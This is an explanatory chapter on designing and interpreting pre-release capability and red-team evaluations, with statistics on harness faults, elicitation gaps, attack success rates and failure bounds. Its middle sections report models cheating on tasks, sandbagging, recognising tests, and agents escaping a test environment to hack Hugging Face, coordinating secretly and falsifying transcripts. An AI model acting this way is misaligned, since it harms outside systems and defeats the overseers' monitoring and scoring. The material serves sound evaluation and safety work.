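The tasks and judges depend on an estimate of N's capabilities that the builders made before N existed, and the first runs on N let them correct that estimate. But a fault in the harness can produce the same score as a weakness in the model, so the builders should start with runs that expose faults in the set-up before running the full set of tests.

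### The first runs

The builders should run the tests on M first. They already have its results on these tasks, so if it now does much worse, something in the set-up has changed. They should compare the results task by task, because comparing totals could miss a fault that affects only a few tasks. If M passed a repair task in all six earlier runs and fails it in all six new runs, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a missing software package or an expired password is more likely.

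Next, the builders can run an early checkpoint of N to find out whether it formats its messages differently from M or needs longer time limits, before a release decision depends on the results. The checkpoint's scores are a poor guide to the finished model. METR also begins by setting up access to a new model and trying to understand how it behaves. It then uses a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, and afterward runs a separate, larger set for the score. If builders kept adjusting the harness until N passed particular tasks, N would score higher on those tasks than on new ones.

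When the builders get the finished model, they can test it on a small sample of tasks from every difficulty level, including levels they expect to be far too easy or too hard. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if early scores come close to an area of concern. Suppose N's builders choose eight tasks from different seeds at each of five levels. If N can do half the tasks at a level, it has a 0.4% chance of failing all eight. Eight failures suggest that N can do far fewer than half the tasks at that level, or that something is broken. Eight passes are less informative, because a model with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of passing all eight. Forty tasks can show roughly where N begins to fail, but they are too few to measure its success rate there.

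Forty transcripts are also few enough for people to read in full, and what they find should determine the next step. If N passes most tasks at the top level by legitimate means, the builders need harder tasks. If it fails because it lost track of its earlier work, misused a tool or ran out of time, they should improve the harness and try again. If its success rate falls steadily as the levels get harder and the failures look genuine, they can run the full set. If N tries to get outside the test environment, they should stop all the runs at once and find out why before continuing.

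Running and correcting METR's full set takes at least one or two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs that may have involved cheating. A developer that leaves three days between the final version and the release will have to accept the first results without correcting their faults.

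### Telling a fault in the test from a fact about the model

Some patterns in the first results should make the builders suspicious. The table lists likely causes and a check for each.

| First results | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| N passes nearly everything | Easy tasks, leaked answers, or a scoring program that accepts wrong solutions | Write a few new tasks at the same level, and run a deliberately wrong solution through the scoring program |
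| N fails nearly everything | Hard or broken tasks, a faulty harness, refusals, or sandbagging | Run M on the same tasks, look for refusals and tool errors, then give N a hint |
| Scores vary erratically | Too few runs, unstable tools, or inconsistent scoring | Repeat one task with identical settings, then change one setting at a time |
| N remarks that it is in a test | An unrealistic scenario, or a habit of the model | Compare two versions of the scenario that differ only in realism |
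| N takes shortcuts | An impossible task, vague instructions, or a tendency to cheat | Have a specialist solve the task, make the rules explicit, and run it again |

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. When N fails everything, reading ten transcripts will reveal most refusals and broken tools. If N was making real attempts, a hint that removes one step can show whether the rest of the task is within its ability. As a last resort, the builders can train N briefly on the task, which restored the hidden performance of AISI's sandbagging models.

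Erratic scores are harder to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum warns that highly variable performance on similar tasks may indicate a problem with the assessment. But some variation among tasks of similar length is normal, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. If N's result on a single task keeps changing, the builders need more runs or a more stable tool. If N always passes one task and always fails a nearly identical one, they should compare how the two are worded and scored.

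After each correction, they have to rerun M as well as N, or an improvement in the harness will look like an improvement from M to N. They should also check some results that look normal, as with the judge's verdicts.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better tools, prompts or settings. An unusually clear example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

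OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although the same model had beaten a full-length video game. OpenAI's researchers read some of the attempts and saw that the model thought for a long time before each action but made little progress. They traced much of this to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The researchers then let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old messages. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

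OpenAI has an interest in making its models and software look good, but ARC Prize later found a large gap itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations.

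| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher one cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Changing the harness had a much larger effect than changing the reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, Astra did half as well with low effort as with no reasoning, and a result this erratic should make a tester check the harness. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes it keeps.

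Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

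N's builders should use a common harness to compare M and N, and the best available harness to estimate how dangerous N could be. They can't measure the gap between the two harnesses on M and assume it will be the same for N. Better settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, but they could not have tripled Astra's score, which was 62.7%.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes failures that are easy to overcome, such as poor prompting and basic tool problems, from limitations that an attacker could overcome only in some situations, and from fundamental limits on a model's ability. The fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness was a basic tool problem, and anyone with ordinary access to OpenAI's models could have avoided it. The Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to the effort a realistic attacker would make. For N, that means using at least the settings its developer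 recommends to customers, since an attacker would get those without any effort.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from near zero to near perfect in six months. A builder who chose it in March for a model due in September would have been right to disregard the low scores, but would have needed a harder test by the time the model arrived.

### When the model outgrows the tests

Even the best harness cannot give a reliable measurement if the suite has too few hard tasks. METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. If a model passes three of five such tasks, its true success rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

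The same model's 80% horizon of about three hours is probably more reliable, because the suite has many more tasks of that length. N's builders could similarly report the highest level at which they still have enough tests, and describe any result above it as a minimum. They could instead write longer tasks, but this is expensive when several professionals have to work for two days or more on each task to establish how long it takes a human.

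### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

Cheating caused a different problem when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

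| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This rule can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with solving software problems that it avoided. A model is likely to cheat most on tasks that it finds difficult, so discarding the runs leaves tasks that are too easy on average. It also left METR with no data for several of the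 long tasks.

Suppose N attempts 20 hard repair tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the builders discard those runs. The most useful next step is to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the 8 tasks again. If N then solves 5 of them, its rate is 55%. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the builders should also test M with the new wording.

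METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion no longer came mainly from the test METR had designed for the purpose. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

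### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use. The easiest way to measure this is to search the model's replies and written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This search misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Testers can also show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and ask which are which. Without the real conversations, a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score.

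Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Suppose N says it is being tested in 30 of 100 conversations with the dishonest manager, and hides a fault in 1 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 70. N may behave better when it recognises a test, but the scenarios it recognised may also have had the least convincing managers. A fairer comparison uses two versions of each scenario, one with ordinary company correspondence and cluttered files and one without. If N mentions being tested less often in the realistic version but hides more faults, the original test probably made N look safer than it is.

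The effect can also go the other way, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents' beliefs about how a hacking test was scored made their behaviour worse. The agents knew that a program would score them, and some had read a paper describing how. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents on a shared message board had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found it, so many continued to break into outside systems for days, which gained them nothing.

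These agents wrote openly about the scoring in their reasoning, but later models may not. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, it approves of OpenAI not training models to remove undesirable thoughts from their reasoning. If N's developer trained N to remove such thoughts, a fall in remarks about tests would no longer show that the scenarios had become more realistic.

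### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running the agents in that incident on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It wanted to measure their full ability, so it left out some of the safeguards in its public products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. They got out and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

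OpenAI gave two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research access to transcripts and messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, and less at stealing answers.

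The difficulty of the tasks helped cause the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that many of the agents involved had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget.

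Testers use difficult tasks and large budgets to find a model's limits. N's builders should still use both, but they can have a specialist check that each task has a solution, give N an acceptable way to report that it is stuck, and raise the budget in steps, reading transcripts before each increase. Deliberately impossible tasks help detect leaked answers, but they are safer to run with a small budget and close monitoring.

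### Misconfiguration or underestimated capability

A model can escape from a test environment because someone set the environment up incorrectly, or because the environment worked as intended and the model was better at hacking than the environment's designers expected. Testers can distinguish these causes by asking whether an environment set up and run as planned would have contained the model.

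In OpenAI's case, the answer is probably no. The company had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", which suggests it had underestimated the models. There were also operational failures. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, were not running on these tests. In late May, a team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, then resumed its hacking tests two days later without understanding how the agents had been communicating.

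Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured evaluations. Correcting the configuration may be enough to fix such a fault. But if the designers underestimated the model, they need a stronger environment and should revise their estimate of the model's capability before choosing its other tests.

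Builders design a test environment's isolation with earlier models in mind, so they should calibrate how hard it is to escape, as they do with the difficulty of tasks. Before N arrives, specialists and the strongest available model can try to break out of a copy that contains nothing valuable. The builders can plant a few weaknesses of known difficulty in the copy to check that these attackers can find them. For the real environment, they should assume that N's capabilities are at the top of the estimated range and use several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw does not let it out. OpenAI is now adding separate layers of isolation and using its own models to test them regularly.

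Monitors also need to be tested and corrected. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from that incident, so they might be slower to detect a different kind of incident. Responders also need the authority to act on an alert. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

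The incident also shows the risk of relying on transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, usually to hide their actions from the scoring program. The changes METR saw were all small, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. N's builders should keep a separate record of N's actions that N cannot edit, and compare it with the transcript.

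OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had begun training its next models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, so Astra may have improved mainly in situations like those in its training. Tests based on a different kind of temptation would show how far the improvement extends.

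### Safety margins and repeat tests

Even with these corrections, the builders' estimate of N will be uncertain. They can allow for this by setting a warning level below the level they consider dangerous. If they measure capability as a time horizon, they could calculate it like this:

warning level = danger level / (growth × elicitation × error)

Here growth is how much the horizon could increase before the next test, elicitation is how much better tools and prompts could increase it, and error is how far the true horizon could exceed the estimate. Suppose the builders consider a 40-hour horizon dangerous and will test N again in three months, while it is still in training. If horizons double every four months, growth is about 1.7. If better tools could increase the horizon by 50% and the true horizon could be twice the estimate, elicitation is 1.5 and error is 2, so the warning level is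 40 / (1.7 × 1.5 × 2), or about 8 hours.

A less precise test needs a larger margin. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 3.5 times its central estimate under the usual rule. With an error that large, the warning level would fall to about 4.5 hours, and many harmless models would cross it. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that all three factors will be at their worst together, which is unlikely. Builders who find this too cautious can test more often or write more tasks near the warning level.

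The Frontier Model Forum also recommends leaving a margin for better elicitation, because people often find new techniques soon after a model's release. Developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited time and decide in advance when to test again. Some also set an increase in performance, or an amount of time, that will trigger a fuller assessment even if the model seems far from the danger level. Because the full set of tests takes so long to run, N's builders would do better to run a small sample at every major checkpoint and the full set at only a few.

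A margin can also cover a model's successors. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. When METR later checked this conclusion on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no important changes in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. Without such a check, developers could keep using a margin chosen for one model to justify releases after later models had exceeded it.

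### When testers cannot rule out a dangerous level

Sometimes the possible range for a model includes the danger level and there is no time for better tests. The developer then has to decide whether to act as if the model has reached it. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost C, and leaving a dangerous model without them would cost L more than that. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a developer that wants the lowest expected cost should add the safeguards when:

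p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above about 5%. Nobody knows L or C precisely, but the formula shows why a developer might apply safeguards to a model that is probably not dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that testing too many models in depth is better than testing too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

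OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It classified Astra at that level on 1 September, before release. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already required monitoring whenever models of Astra's class used tools, because they "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

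For dangerous capabilities, this precaution has to start before the first test. The model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so safeguards that depended on a release decision would not have contained it. N's builders will have no results when they choose the safeguards for its first run, so they should base those safeguards on the top of their forecast range. They can relax the safeguards later if the tests rule out the higher levels. But if the tests are too weak to rule anything out, every new model will be put in the highest category, and the classification will no longer help anyone decide which models need the most protection.

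## What a result without failures can show

Suppose N's builders have checked the judge, repaired the harness, run the full set of tests and found no case of N hiding a fault. They can calculate how much this result should reassure them, but the calculation depends on how likely the attacker was to find a failure if N had one, which is hard to measure on a new model.

### The failure rates that a clean result rules out

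If N fails at a true rate of p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The rate at which this chance falls to 5% is the usual upper limit for p, and it is approximately:

95% upper bound = 3 / n

If 299 tests find no failures, the builders can rule out failure rates above about 1%. With 520 tests, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set, they can rule out rates above about 0.6%. N could still fail at a much lower rate. If it fails once in 10,000 repairs, 520 tests have a 95% chance of finding nothing, but a million repairs after release would include about 100 hidden faults.

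The bound covers only the failures that the judge catches, so the builders should divide it by the share caught. If the judge catches 40% of N's hidden faults, 299 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%.

The tests also have to be independent, which generated tests rarely are. In the earlier example, 5,000 tests from 50 seeds carried about as much information as 163 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out failure rates above about 1.8%, but a builder who put 5,000 into the formula would claim 0.06%. Even weak similarity between tests raises the bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. In that case, 520 prompts would count as only about 153 independent ones (29%), and the bound would rise from 0.6% to 2%. This correction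 is approximate, and Kaur recommends publishing a bound from a statistical model that accounts directly for the clustering.

Language models also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% drew at least one. Llama looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers but did worse after about 1,000 answers per request.

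Some of this increase may come from the judge. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, that alone would give 63% of the requests at least one apparent failure. But the general conclusion seems sound. One random answer per prompt is enough to estimate how often an average user would get a harmful reply, but not what a persistent user could get.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, the most effective rewrite raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. Finding no failures with one wording is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to the same request in other wordings.

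### How far a clean result should change the odds

The 3/n bound limits how often this attacker succeeds against N, but a developer usually wants to know whether N is safe enough to release. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. If q1 is the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q0 is the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model, then n clean trials multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by:

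[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that N is unsafe. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, a single clean trial multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. A 50% probability that N is unsafe would fall to 10%. With q1 = q0 = 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a clean trial provides no evidence, because the attacker finds failures in unsafe and acceptable models equally often.

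A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a good test. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five clean trials give 2.92 bits, less than one trial of the better procedure. The difference per trial is about fivefold, not the two orders of magnitude that Kaur gives in a caption. For N, q0 might be this high if the judge misclassified clumsy repairs as sabotage.

A trial here means a whole adaptive campaign. An attacker that sends the target a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, the builders have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

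A fixed prompt provides much less evidence than a campaign, because even an unsafe model fails on few prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, about 4,400 clean prompts provide as much evidence as one clean campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. The table gives Kaur's calculations for other rates.

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Clean tests needed to rule out that rate at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold, if an acceptable model fails half as often |
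|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that existing public test sets are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For those, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence, because a larger set of fixed prompts would be impractical.

A result without failures can't prove that a model is incapable of them. One reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, although one failure in 520 tests may still be compatible with a low failure rate.

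Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. The arithmetic above is correct apart from the caption, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the underlying bound dates from 1983. Kaur uses the values of q1 and q0 as illustrations and did not measure them for any real attacker.

### When the attacker's record comes from weaker models

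To estimate q1, testers need a model they know is unsafe, such as one with a planted fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure finds the problem. Before N exists, its builders can only plant faults in M or in weaker models. An attacker that finds nine in ten of those faults may find a much smaller share of the faults in N.

Suppose q1 falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while q0 stays at 0.1. A clean campaign then multiplies the odds that N is unsafe by 0.8/0.9. This is 0.17 bits of evidence, about a nineteenth of what a clean campaign gave when q1 was 0.9. The table shows the probability that N is unsafe after different numbers of clean campaigns, starting from 50%.

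| Clean campaigns | If q1 is 0.9 | If q1 is 0.2 | If q1 is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 44% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 36% | 22% |

The last column is the most realistic for a new model, because the builders don't know whether their attacker still works. Five clean campaigns leave a 22% chance that N is unsafe. Using the average q1, 0.55, would give 3%, which is much too optimistic. Further clean campaigns add little evidence, since they could all have missed a failure for the same reason. The builders would learn more by finding out which value of q1 is right.

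A fall to 0.2 is plausible. With the slope from Panfilov and colleagues' forecasts, an attacker that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed about 61% of the time against a target one unit more capable, and 22% against a target two units more capable. Their formula describes attacks on safeguards, so it is only a rough guide for other tests. Kaur adds that q1 will be too high if the new model recognises the test and behaves better, which the model with the planted fault might not do. GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 is similarly hard to interpret, because GPT-Red's record against earlier models doesn't establish how often it would find weaknesses in an unsafe model as capable as GPT-5.6.

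Once N is available, the builders can plant faults in copies of it and measure q1 again. They need more than a few campaigns, because even if the attacker finds the fault in nine of ten, the true rate could be as low as about 55%. At that rate, a clean campaign only halves the odds that the model has the fault. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model that is known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0, which is cautious because it makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

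How much evidence the builders need depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, Kaur's rule requires a result without failures to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. That takes three campaigns when q1 is 0.9 and 40 when q1 is 0.2.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

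A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests that produced none, by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

For each prompt, they estimated p, the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, and converted it to a score:

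score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, so riskier prompts have higher scores. They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or one in a million should exceed. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10^−6. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, and the riskiest of 10 million about once in 80.

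Jones and colleagues used a small sample of prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt in a much larger sample. In their main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

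Some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of these probabilities were tiny, and the difference between one in a trillion and one in a billion might not affect a decision.

The main experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and checked them for a key word. In some cases, no prompt in the small sample succeeded more than half the time, but one in the larger sample did. The method predicted that success in 75% of these cases.

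The forecasts can also help a team choose an attacker. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better in most cases. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, their choice was correct 79% of the time.

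The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the small sample contains the same kinds of prompts as real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the second assumption can fail when a dangerous kind of prompt is rare. If it makes up 0.32% of all prompts, a sample of 44 will usually contain none, while 891 later prompts will usually contain at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

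They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the later set was only about eight times the size of the first.

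Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues report that they could use a 30% sample of their rewritten requests to predict the worst risk on new prompts. They split the rewrites at random, so the sample and the new prompts probably contained versions of the same requests, which made the test easier.

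Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The builders would have to measure the scores on N itself, because M's scores describe M's weaknesses. They would also need many conversations with the dishonest manager, and the forecast would still not cover a new kind of argument that someone invents after release. The method is therefore more useful for estimating how a known attack will scale up than for ruling out unknown ones.

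### Why attack success rates often cannot be ranked together

If N's builders do find failures, they may want to compare N's attack success rate with M's or with published figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that such comparisons are often meaningless, because the figures measure different things.

The number of attempts is the most obvious difference. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. It counted a request as a success for the new method if the best of 392 answers was harmful, but the older method got only one answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new method was better.

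Repeating a request can succeed without a specialised attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports sending 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attack's apparent success came from repetition.

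Differences in the judge's errors between models, as in the earlier example of M and N, can distort a comparison even if the judge is equally accurate overall on both. Suppose two models each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 76% of one model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless answers, it records a failure rate of 46%. With figures of 90% and 30% for the other model, it records 60%.

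Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one published comparison, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Results also depend on the choice of requests. One dataset included ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's policy on political activities, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* finds that only one clearly did. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

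The builders should therefore compare N with M using the same tasks, attacker, attempt limit and standard of failure, and measure the judge's errors separately for each model. The comparison also needs more tests than simply putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 tests per model. Even then, the result applies to this attacker, and a stronger attacker might reverse which model fails more often.

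### What a report needs to state

Readers can't interpret a result without failures unless they know how the testers obtained it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and tests. In that result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

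The table shows what N's builders might report, with invented figures.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and threat model | N hides a fault from a specialist reviewer at a manager's request |
| Target | The release version of N, with its harness, settings and safeguards |
| Attacker and attempt limit | M plays the manager, with up to ten conversations per program |
| What counts as one test | One program, including all its conversations |
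| Result | 0 failures in 500 tests |
| Overlap between tests | 100 seeds with five tests each and a correlation of 0.2, worth about 278 independent tests |
| Judge's accuracy on N | Catches 85% of planted faults and flags 1% of honest repairs |
| q1 and where it comes from | The attacker's success rate on copies of N with planted faults, with its uncertainty |
| q0 | An upper limit from models that the builders consider acceptable |
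| Difference from real use | No attacks that continue over several days |

Kaur also recommends setting the target failure rate and release criteria before running the tests, so that a developer can't choose a convenient standard afterwards.

With these figures, the builders could say with 95% confidence that M, given ten conversations per program, would get N to hide a fault in fewer than about 1.3% of similar programs. The 278 independent tests give a bound of about 1.1%, which rises to about 1.3% when divided by 0.85 to allow for the judge's misses. To claim anything about a stronger attacker, the builders would need to show that M still finds most of the faults planted in N.
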